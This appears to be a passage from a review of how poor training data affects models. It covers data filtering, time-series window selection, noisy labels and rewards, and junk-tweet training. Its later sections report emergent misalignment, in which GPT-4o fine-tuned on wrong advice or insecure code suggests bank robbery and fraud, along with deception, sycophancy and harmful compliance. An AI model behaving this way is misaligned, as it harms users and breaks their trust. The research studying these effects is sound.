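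To see how the crossover moves, they enlarged the sample and compared it only with its RefinedWeb version. With a billion parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text began to outperform the one trained on filtered text after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. A pool 15 times as large needed about 150 times as much training to reach the crossover. At 10 billion tokens, a model with 80 million parameters showed no crossover, while larger models reached it in far fewer passes.

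From these measurements they extrapolated to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens and estimated that training would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations. They used two rules for how training should grow, which gave similar totals but imply very different models. Training takes about 6 × (tokens processed) × (parameters) operations. At 10^30 operations, four passes over the pool correspond to a model with roughly 170 trillion parameters, while training on 600 tokens per parameter corresponds to about 17 trillion parameters and some 40 passes.

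Both are far off. Mohri and colleagues put the largest pretraining runs at around 5 × 10^26 operations, 2,000 times less than the predicted figure, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030. The prediction is also a long extrapolation, because the billion-parameter model reached its crossover on the 10-billion-token sample after roughly 6 × 10^20 operations, about nine orders of magnitude earlier. The fitted lines are almost perfectly straight, but results from small models can't show whether the trend bends at larger scales. The prediction also doesn't cover DCLM-Baseline, which is filtered much more strictly than RefinedWeb.

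Loss is also a disputable measure. A loss of 3.37 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 3%, so these models are weak by current standards. Results on three sets of easy questions showed roughly the same trends as loss but were much noisier. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Thiziri Nait Saada and colleagues, which found that a quality classifier may improve benchmark scores without improving the loss on high-quality text. A comparison based on loss could therefore undervalue such a filter. However, the test texts came from C4 and FineWeb-Edu, which are filtered collections, so they resemble what filters keep, and the unfiltered sample still gave a lower loss on them.

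Several features of a real pretraining run could shift the crossover in either direction. The full archive contains many more duplicates than a small random sample, and the experiments in the previous section showed that repeated text can do considerable harm. The pool also predates 2023 and probably holds little model-written text. Adding high-quality synthetic text might raise the computing budget at which unfiltered data wins, or make the poor pages unnecessary. Developers also filter data to keep harmful material from shaping a model's behaviour, which loss doesn't capture.

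Filtering still helps at any compute budget available today, and a strict filter is best when computing power is the bottleneck, as Mohri and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a 2025 study in which Alex Fang and colleagues repeated high-quality text until it matched a loosely filtered collection in size, and found that the repeated text could give better results at small budgets. Both the image and the text experiments support loosening the filter as the budget grows relative to the supply of good data, because keeping only the best 2% discards text that a large model could learn from.

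### Choosing training windows for time series

Developers of time-series foundation models, which forecast new series without further training, also have to decide which data to leave out. Their collections contain hundreds of billions of readings, many of which come from idle sensors or repeat the same daily cycle.

Li, Song and Wang (2026), in *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models*, come closest to the design of DataComp. Their pool combines more than 100 datasets with 4.64 million series. They use a trained forecaster to predict the end of each training window from its beginning, rank the windows by loss, and keep the middle of the ranking. Windows with a very low loss mostly repeat simple patterns, so the model learns little from them. Those with a very high loss often contain a jump that can't be predicted from the earlier readings. Training on such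 a jump changes the parameters a lot but doesn't help with other series.

The researchers trained three forecasters from scratch on the full pool, on random subsets and on the selected windows, with the same number of training steps. The table gives the average error on 91 forecasting tasks relative to a simple method that repeats the last season, so a value below 1 means a lower error than that method's.

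| Training windows | Chronos-Bolt | Moirai | TimesFM 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.796 | 1.017 | 0.813 |
| random 80% | 0.799 | 1.022 | 0.835 |
| middle 80% by loss | 0.777 | 1.005 | 0.804 |
| middle 60% by loss | 0.801 | 1.031 | 0.823 |
| middle 40% by loss | 0.803 | 1.050 | 0.821 |

Dropping the easiest tenth and the hardest tenth of the windows lowered the error of all three models by 1% to 2%. Dropping more made every model worse than training on everything. When trained on 40% of the windows, Moirai had a higher error with the selected windows than with a random subset (1.050 against 1.026), which contradicts the paper's general claim that its selection beats random choice.

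Gains this small could partly be luck. In a further test on five standard datasets, TimesFM had a lower squared error on four of them when trained on a random 80% of the windows than when trained on every window. Throwing away random windows shouldn't help, so differences of that size probably reflect ordinary variation between runs. Still, training on the middle 80% did better than training on the full pool on all five datasets.

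The researchers rank windows within each source dataset. Ranking the whole pool at once gave worse forecasts, probably because it can remove nearly all the windows from a naturally noisy source and leave a gap in coverage. The choice of scoring model also matters. TimesFM and a small Chronos-Bolt model ranked the windows' difficulty similarly (rank correlation 0.83), but the rankings from TimesFM and a small Moirai model were only weakly related (0.25). Moirai trained on windows TimesFM had chosen did slightly worse than Moirai trained on the full pool.

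Other developers change how often a model trains on each dataset. *KAIROS* (Feng, Lan and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 300 billion real readings into five tiers by predictability. The top tier has clear cycles and trends with little noise, the next has equally clear ones with more noise, and the lower tiers have faint or irregular patterns. The model trains on all the data but samples the predictable tiers more often. Without the tiers, its relative error rose from 0.738 to 0.748. Removing any one of its three main architectural components raised it more, to between 0.753 and 0.767.

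Feng and colleagues also swapped training collections between models. Chronos-Bolt's score improved from 0.808 to 0.781 when it trained on their collection instead of its own, and their model's score worsened from 0.738 to 0.761 when it trained on Chronos-Bolt's. Switching models on the same data changed the score by nearly twice as much as switching collections did. The collections also differ in size and subject matter, so the effect of quality alone is likely smaller.

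Companies that monitor computer systems have plenty of raw readings and use stricter rules to filter them. *This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025) describes Toto, a forecaster from the monitoring company Datadog trained on 2.36 trillion readings, 43% of them from the company's own systems. Many of the raw measurements were too sparse or noisy to be useful, so the team selected those that engineers had put on dashboards or in alerts, assuming that people look at the series that matter. This filter needs no scoring model.

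Gou, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Time Series Model Technical Report*, describe more explicit rules. They drop windows with long flat stretches or very few distinct values, and windows where a steady series suddenly jumps in the part the model has to predict. They keep only some of the windows that look like pure noise, and only some from each group of nearly identical windows. When the training data contained too many raw counters, which only go up, the model tended to continue any series as a straight line, so the team converted the counters into changes from one reading to the next.

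Neither company's report compares a model trained on the curated data with one trained on the raw data, so the value of these rules remains untested. Gou and colleagues applied similar rules to their own monitoring benchmark, so it does little to test how a model trained without sudden jumps handles them, even though jumps occur in the systems the model will monitor.

### The three kinds of data compared

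How much data filters can usefully remove varies widely. The best filter for captioned pictures removed about 90% of the largest pool, and the DCLM-Baseline filters remove about 98% of web text, but removing more than 20% of the time-series windows made forecasts worse. The time-series pool consists of datasets already assembled for research, while the other two pools come almost straight from the web.

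How bad examples do harm also depends on the type of data. A caption unrelated to its picture acts like a wrong label, and a model needs many correct pairs to outweigh it. Junk text is usually recognizable within a few words, so a large model can learn to predict it separately. A sudden jump in a time series is harder to anticipate because the readings before it look the same as those before an uneventful hour. Extra model capacity probably helps least with these jumps.

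Filtering images and text helped less when models were trained for longer. Li and colleagues trained every version of a forecaster for the same number of steps, so it is not yet clear whether longer training would also let a forecaster trained on all the windows catch up with one trained on the selected 80%.

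## Fine-tuning with wrong labels and wrong answers

Fine-tuning datasets are usually far smaller than pretraining collections, so they contain fewer correct examples to outweigh the wrong ones. Incorrect advice in a fine-tuning dataset can change a model's behaviour on unrelated questions, but in classification and mathematics, wrong labels mainly reduce accuracy. The size of the loss depends on how training uses the label. A text classifier learns from every wrong label, while a model trained by reinforcement learning learns from a wrong answer only if one of its own attempts matches it.

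### Text classifiers

Most work on label noise in text has used BERT, a pretrained transformer that Google released in 2018, and its relatives. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) tested methods that model, clean or filter wrong labels during fine-tuning. Across several types of noise, these methods did not always improve BERT's accuracy and sometimes lowered it. This may be because BERT had already learned useful features from pretraining without labels, which also protected image networks from label noise.

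An August 2026 experiment tested whether better labels or a better model helps more. The researcher trained three classifiers on five labelled text datasets. One was a linear classifier that uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs, and the other two were DistilBERT and RoBERTa, both relatives of BERT. A detector flagged examples whose labels conflicted with a linear classifier's predictions. The researcher then deleted some or all of the flagged examples, or gave them the labels the detector suggested.

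On a collection of customer requests where the detector flagged 3.7% of the labels, RoBERTa's best F1 score was 0.98 and the linear classifier's was 0.92. On Yelp reviews, where the task is to predict the number of stars, the detector flagged 33.9% of the labels. RoBERTa scored higher on the original reviews, with 0.63 against 0.54, but the linear classifier scored higher after the researcher deleted every flagged review, with 0.80 against 0.75.

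That reversal is weak evidence for simple models. The researcher cross-validated on the repaired collection, so the test data also lacked the flagged reviews, which were ones where a linear classifier had disagreed with the label. If a classifier gets 54% of reviews right, removing a third of all reviews, all of which it got wrong, raises its score to about 82% even if it learned nothing new.

The noise rates in this experiment are also estimates. On CIFAR-10 images with 25% artificial label errors, the detector's F1 score for finding wrong labels was only 0.52 for random errors and 0.43 for class-dependent ones. Some apparent errors may be matters of judgment, such as a three-star review that reads like a four-star one.

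Replacing labels worked less well than deleting examples. On Yelp, RoBERTa scored 0.67 after relabelling and 0.75 after deletion. On the customer requests, both transformers got steadily worse as the researcher replaced more labels. The suggested labels came from a linear classifier, which was the weaker model on that collection.

On the fifth collection, of artificially generated support tickets, no combination of model and repair scored above 0.28. Guessing among the five classes gives 0.20. The detector flagged 55% of the labels, but if the labels have nothing to do with the text, 80% of them are wrong.

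### Rewards for matching a stored answer

Developers of language models now often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to improve mathematical reasoning and programming. Each training problem comes with a stored answer or with tests that a program must pass. The model samples a group of solutions to each problem, often 8 or 16. A checker gives a reward of 1 to each solution whose final answer matches the stored one and 0 to the others. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

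The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), weights each solution by

*A* = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of 16 solutions match, each match gets a weight of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If only one matches, its weight is 3.87. If none match, every weight is zero and the problem has no direct effect on the model.

A wrong stored answer does harm only if the model can produce it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, using a problem about the force of wind on a sail. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on that problem alone with different stored answers, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

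| Stored answer | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| 12.7, the correct value | 73.4% |
| 12.8, the slightly inaccurate value in the dataset | 74.8% |
| 4, wrong but within the model's reach | 57.0% |
| a huge number that the model never produced | 64.4% |
| untrained model | 36.0% |

The impossible answer did less harm than the plausible one. With it, the model scored close to the 63.4% it reached when trained with no reward for answers, only a loss term that encourages varied outputs.

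The large gain from a single problem also matters for interpreting noise experiments, because much of it comes from teaching the model to finish its solution and put the answer where the checker looks. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the correct format, the model's average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 28.7%, compared with 35.9% after training on 1,209 problems with correct answers.

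### Active and inactive wrong answers

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong stored answer active if the model has some chance of producing it and inactive if it has none. An inactive answer makes the problem useless for training, while an active one rewards a mistake. To compare the two, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a general model, on 800 mathematics problems. The inactive answers were text that the model was very unlikely to write, and the active ones were wrong answers that it had just produced during training.

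| Share of wrong answers | Average on six mathematics tests, inactive | Average on six mathematics tests, active | Average on three other tests, inactive | Average on three other tests, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |
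| untrained model | 24.8% | 24.8% | 27.7% | 27.7% |

The model still improved greatly when 90% of the answers were inactive, which left only 80 useful problems, but it ended up worse than before training when 90% were active. At intermediate noise levels, the two kinds of noise had similar effects on mathematics but clearly different effects on the other tests, which cover general science and academic questions.

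Inactive answers do harm partly by reducing the amount of usable data. With half the answers wrong, increasing the number of problems from 800 to 4,000 raised the mathematics average from 36.1% to 40.5% for inactive noise and from 35.5% to 37.8% for active noise.

Yang and colleagues also found that early in training, the model's accuracy rose almost as fast on problems with wrong stored answers as on the rest, much as image networks learn the general pattern before they memorise errors. Skills learned from correctly labelled problems carry over. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that correct answers win in this early phase if the noise rate stays below

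ρ = *γG*ᶜ / (*γG*ᶜ + *G*ⁿ),

where *G*ᶜ and *G*ⁿ are the average sizes of the weights on problems with correct and wrong answers, and *γ* measures how much learning from a correct problem helps on the others. If *γG*ᶜ is twice *G*ⁿ, the limit is two thirds. With no carry-over it is zero, so the tolerable noise rate depends on the model and the problems.

### Checkers that make random mistakes

A checker can also fail when the stored answer is right, for example when a program passes because the tests miss a bug. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a checker that makes such mistakes at random on each attempt. They summarise its quality as

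*J* = P(right solution passes) − P(wrong solution passes).

If *p* is the probability that the model's attempt at a problem is wrong, GRPO changes it at the rate

−η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is positive, *p* falls towards zero however noisy the checker is. If *J* is negative, the model gets worse until it always fails. At *J* = 0 nothing changes on average.

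Random mistakes therefore delay learning without lowering the final accuracy. Late in training, *p* is approximately √(*f*(1 − *f*)) / (η*Jt*) after *t* steps, where *f* is the share of right solutions that the checker rejects. Training with a checker that misjudges 30% of all attempts takes about three times as many steps to reach a given *p* as training with one that misjudges 10%. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. Accuracy on new tasks rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

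Unlike a random mistake, a wrong stored answer stays the same on every attempt, so correct solutions to that problem never pass. *J* for the problem is zero if no wrong solution matches the stored answer, and negative if some do. The reassuring result for random mistakes therefore does not cover wrong stored answers that some solutions match, even if such answers make up a small share of the dataset.

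### Why studies disagree about the safe noise rate

Wang and colleagues gave 60% of their 1,209 problems random wrong answers, and the model's average score on the six mathematics tests fell only from 35.9% to 34.6%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also reports considerable robustness, but not for every model. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) concludes that no noise rate is safe.

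| Study | Models | Source of the wrong answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | correct answers changed by a small random amount or in sign | little loss at 60%, more at 90% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | the model's own most frequent wrong answer | near the clean level up to 30% in most settings; Qwen keeps its gains up to 70% in mathematics and science; other pairings degrade from 50% |
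| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | wrong answers that the same model had generated | steady decline, from 1.5% at 10% noise to 9.8% at 100% |

Zhu and Kang began with a dataset that Rulin Shao and colleagues had used in 2025 to argue that training on entirely wrong answers lowers performance on MATH-500 by less than 5%. Many of the supposedly wrong answers were right, either because a problem had several valid answers or because the software did not recognise the same answer in another form. Zhu and Kang checked the dataset with language models and by hand, removed 16.4% of the examples and kept 12,769 problems.

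Training on this cleaned-up set of wrong answers lowered the model's score on MATH-500 by 9.0% compared with training on correct answers. On the AIME, a much harder competition, the drop was 10.0% in the main results and 11.4% in a separate comparison of noise rates. The model did no better than one rewarded only for the correct format. It also earned rewards far more easily than with correct answers, because the wrong answers were mistakes it already tended to make.

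The source of the wrong answers explains much of the gap between the results of Wang and colleagues and those of Zhu and Kang. A random change to a correct answer seldom matches a mistake the model makes, so most of the wrong answers in the 2025 experiment probably had no effect on training. The test was also easy to pass, because 60% noise left about 480 correctly labelled problems, and a single one was enough to bring the average to 35.0%.

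The measured effect of wrong answers also depends on the baseline. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 90% wrong answers lowered the average to 31.2%, removing about a quarter of the gain from training. But the format alone accounts for the rise from the untrained model's score to 28.7%. Correct answers added the remaining 7.2 points, of which 90% noise removed 4.7 and 60% noise removed 1.3.

The source of the wrong answers cannot explain why the results of Rahman and colleagues differ from those of Zhu and Kang, because both used wrong answers that the model itself produced. The selection of problems may explain part of the difference. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so the model could already solve every problem some of the time before training. An unfiltered dataset also includes problems that are too hard for the model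 to learn from.

They also judged the results differently. Rahman and colleagues count a model as robust if its scores stay close to those from clean training, or if it keeps improving despite the noise. Zhu and Kang count any measurable loss against robustness. A loss of 1.5% at 10% noise could therefore count as robust or not, depending on the standard. The large losses at 100% noise are little evidence of what happens at 30% or even 70%, where many correct answers remain. The results still conflict somewhat at medium noise rates. With half the answers wrong, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of more than 3% on MATH-500 for a Qwen mathematics model, the kind that stayed robust at up to 70% noise in Rahman and colleagues' experiments.

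So the three results conflict less than their main claims suggest. For a Qwen model on mathematics, a moderate share of wrong answers probably lowers performance by a few percent, and by more if those answers are common mistakes. No one has trained the same model on the same problems with all three kinds of wrong answers, so it is uncertain how much each explanation contributes.

In their most extreme test, Zhu and Kang replaced every answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. The model should rarely match these numbers, yet it ended up 6.7% to 27.8% less accurate than before training. This may be because the GRPO formula gives a very large weight to a single lucky match among 16 attempts, so a few accidental rewards could cause large, unhelpful changes to the model.

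### Why some models resist better

Rahman and colleagues found that Meta's Llama models lost accuracy in mathematics and science once half the training answers were wrong. Their training rewards in mathematics rose almost as fast with wrong answers as with correct ones, which suggests that the models were memorising answers. The same happened to the Qwen models on puzzles about graphs, a subject rare in pretraining data.

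Further training can change how robust either model family is. When a language model graded the solutions, it judged that Llama often reached correct answers through steps that did not support them. Rahman and colleagues therefore trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. After both steps, the model improved with reinforcement learning even when 70% of the stored answers were wrong. At that noise rate, training on the worked solutions alone was not enough.

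### Real errors and attempts to repair them

Errors made by people can be as harmful as artificial ones. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected the stored queries by hand. They found errors in 372 (62%). They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions, and scored them on a separately corrected test set. Training on the original version lowered accuracy by 5.7% to 12.1%. Because only the stored queries differed, this is the most direct evidence that real errors harm this kind of training, although the dataset is small.

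Changing the algorithm did not make up for the wrong answers. With half the answers wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO, and none improved accuracy by more than 2% on all tests at once. One variant corrects the rewards for a known noise rate but assumes that errors are random. On the BIRD questions, models trained with it were 5.1% to 16.3% behind those trained on corrected data.

Yang and colleagues had more success correcting the answers during training. Their method replaces a stored answer with the model's own most frequent answer if that answer stays the same over time and becomes steadily more common. With half the answers wrong, this raised the mathematics average from 35.5% to 41.9% for active noise and from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive noise. A standard method for image classifiers, which trains only on the examples with the lowest loss, cut the active-noise average to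 18.1%. In this kind of training, a low loss often means that all attempts at a problem were right or all were wrong, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

The replacement method relies on the most frequent answer usually being right, as it was in more than 90% of the replacements in these tests. It could fail on questions like those in BIRD if the model misreads an ambiguous question the same way as the person who wrote the stored query. The model's attempts would then match the wrong answer, and the method would keep it.

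## How poor training data changes behaviour beyond accuracy

Defects in training data can change a model in ways that accuracy does not measure. Biased labels can make a model less fair while barely changing its overall accuracy, and duplicates lead language models to copy their training text. Poor text can also make a language model skip reasoning steps, comply with harmful requests or give dangerous advice on subjects the text never mentions.

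### Popular posts and clickbait

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether further training on trivial social-media posts harms a finished language model. They drew on a million public posts from Twitter, now X, and defined junk in two ways. Their engagement definition uses only length and reactions. Junk posts have fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while the comparison posts have more than 100 tokens and no reactions. For their content definition, a language model marked conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims, clickbait and showy lifestyle posts as junk. Three human annotators agreed with its labels 76% of the time.

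For each definition, Xing and colleagues mixed junk and comparison posts in five proportions to make training sets of about 1.22 million tokens each. They trained four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on these sets, then fine-tuned every model on the same 5,000 requests paired with good answers, a step called instruction tuning. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive of the four, under the engagement definition. The science questions are school-level and multiple-choice, and the model answers them step by step. The long-context tasks require it to find or combine details in about 4,000 tokens of text. The risk score is a rating of its responses to harmful requests, and lower is better.

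| Training posts | Science questions | Long-context tasks | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| 0% junk | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Making a fifth of the training data junk had almost no effect, and the harm grew as the share of junk rose. Under the content definition, only pure junk clearly damaged reasoning. Llama scored 67.7 on the science questions after training on junk alone, but 77.6 when a fifth of the posts were good. Other models lost less. Under the engagement definition, pure junk lowered Qwen3 4B's score on the science questions by about four points, compared with 15 for Llama.

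The evidence on safety is weaker, because training on the comparison posts also raised the risk score. Llama's score rose from 61.4 to 83.8 after training on posts that the content definition rated as good, and to 84.4 after training on junk, so most of the rise comes from training on tweets of any kind. Xing and colleagues also gave the models a personality test, but the results were inconsistent. Under the content definition, Llama's psychopathy score was 26 with no junk, 9 with 80% junk and 46 with 100% junk.

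In 84% of its failures on the science questions after junk training, the model answered without reasoning first. The shortness of the posts could have taught this habit, so the experiment tested length and popularity, the two parts of the engagement definition, separately. Choosing posts by length alone lowered the science score by 10 points, and choosing them by popularity alone lowered it by 17. Length had a slightly larger effect than popularity on the long-context tasks. Popular posts were also angrier and more negative than unpopular ones, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of tone.

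Later training repaired only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues raised the number of instruction-tuning examples from 5,000 to 50,000, which together contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The best repaired models still trailed the original by 17 points on the science questions, 9 on the long-context tasks and 17 on risk, compared with 20, 23 and 27 points in the main experiment. Further pretraining on clean web text helped less than instruction tuning.

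The result is weak evidence about ordinary pretraining, in which tweets are a small part of trillions of tokens and are mixed with other text. These models had finished pretraining and were then trained only on tweets, going through them three times. The experiment is closer to a company updating a model with a feed of recent posts. It also compares extremes, since the long comparison posts come from the longest 1% of the collection. With a learning rate a tenth as high, most of the decline disappeared. The models were also small, and the filtering experiments by Mohri and colleagues suggest that larger ones can learn to handle junk separately when it appears alongside good text.

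### Bad advice that spreads

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on bad examples of one narrow task.

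Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using bad advice on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on one type of answer at a time and tested them on 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

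Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects tested caused misalignment, while models trained on correct answers stayed aligned. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm on average than obvious ones, so someone skimming a dataset could miss the more harmful errors. Misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers.

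To find out why narrow fine-tuning had broader effects, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, of which only a few are active at once. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning. The one that controlled misalignment most strongly was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

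One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, some of them malicious or careless. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens its tendency to imitate those people, because doing so makes the wrong answers more likely and so lowers the loss. The model then also imitates their other habits when it responds on other subjects.

### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues then mixed correct and incorrect examples, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers (1,500 examples) were subtly wrong. With insecure code it took 75% (4,500 examples), and the effect was mild. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Bad data can therefore change a model without raising its misalignment score.

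Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o on programming, finance, health and law. They made between 10% and 90% of the 6,000 examples wrong and repeated each setting three times. Their account of small amounts of bad data is contradictory. They report in the discussion that 10% to 25% wrong examples raised dangerous and misaligned answers by an order of magnitude, but in the results they call the effect of those shares insignificant. There they describe noticeable moral misalignment only above 75% wrong examples, and none for code.

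The warning about 10% also rests on a comparison with the original GPT-4o, because none of the study's fine-tuning runs used only correct examples. Some of the harm may therefore come from fine-tuning itself. The original model gave one dangerous answer across about 400 test questions, so a tenfold increase would mean only about ten. The OpenAI results are a better guide, and both studies found that the harm from training on bad code spreads less than the harm from bad advice.

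These shares describe errors scattered through a dataset, but when someone plants documents on purpose, a small fixed number can matter more than their share of the dataset.

Undoing the misalignment took far fewer examples than causing it. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it further on secure ones, four at a time. After 35 steps, or fewer than 200 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%, the result of a single ambiguous answer. The same number of correct health answers, which were unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%. In a wider set of harmful behaviours, some had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, which suggests that unrelated examples suppress the broader misalignment more than they suppress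 the writing of insecure code.

Such quick recovery isn't a general rule. It contrasts with the junk-trained Llama model, which 50,000 good examples did not restore.

### Doubts about how common the effect is

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested for emergent misalignment in 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. One copy of each model was fine-tuned on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of the bad examples from that of fine-tuning itself. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what they would do after a betrayal, and another model scored the completions.

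Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three other models became misaligned in one run. Misalignment tended to increase with model size (a correlation of 0.67, counting GPT-4o, which also became misaligned).

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved versions of each model during training and looked for the last one that did not differ significantly from its secure-code copy. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, this last safe version had already learned at least 90% of the skill of writing insecure code. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. DeepSeek-V3.1's last safe version came at step 8 of 40. The models mostly learned the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping early prevented the broader misalignment. OpenAI does not release intermediate versions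 of GPT-4o, so for that model they cut the learning rate to 3% of its usual value. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the skill.

Early stopping was less effective against bad advice. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and no early stopping point that kept 90% of the skill prevented it. Some of the measured misalignment directly reflects the training, because medical advice is closer to the test, which includes questions about harm and safety. Still, seven of the 12 also became less truthful on a separate test of common misconceptions. On prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B also did about as badly as the fully trained one.

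How often misalignment appears also depends on the questions the model is asked. Betley and colleagues reported their main results on eight questions that they picked after seeing the answers, because the answers were interesting. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on those eight questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, published a benchmark that scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, dangerous content and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It has 3,202 test items and leaves out those on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. If a model showed a behaviour at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, its shift is

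Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

A rise from 10% to 28% gives 0.18/0.90 = 0.2, a fifth of the possible increase. A negative Δ means the behaviour became rarer.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and averaged the shifts for each model. The averages ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to almost zero for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to model size. Their largest model has 70 billion parameters, so they could not test the pattern that Schreiber and Goldstein saw above 200 billion. Some of the spread may not reflect differences in alignment. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, and the fine-tuning method may have reached too few of Qwen3.8's layers to change its behaviour. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so a different random seed could also change the ranking.

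The older eight-question score tracked the overall size of the shift well (a rank correlation of 0.84) but was much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a score of zero on the eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the old questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. OpenAI's 25% and 75% thresholds therefore apply to one fairly strict score, and a measure of deception or discrimination could detect a change at a lower share of bad data.

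### Toxic text in pretraining

Many developers remove insulting and hateful text before pretraining because they expect a model to imitate it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether removal still helps when developers later train or steer the model away from toxic language. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model with a billion parameters, each on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text. They varied the share of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language, from 0% to 25% of the training data by adding posts while keeping the amount of clean text constant.

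They then applied inference-time intervention, which steers a model by changing its internal activity while it writes. The method uses linear classifiers, each of which tells toxic text from harmless text using the output of one attention head, a small unit inside a transformer layer. It selects the 30 heads with the most accurate classifiers and pushes their output away from the toxic direction as the model writes. The table compares the model trained without 4chan text to the one trained with 10%, using toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The loss on ordinary web text shows how much each treatment reduces general ability.

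| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| polite instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
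| strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

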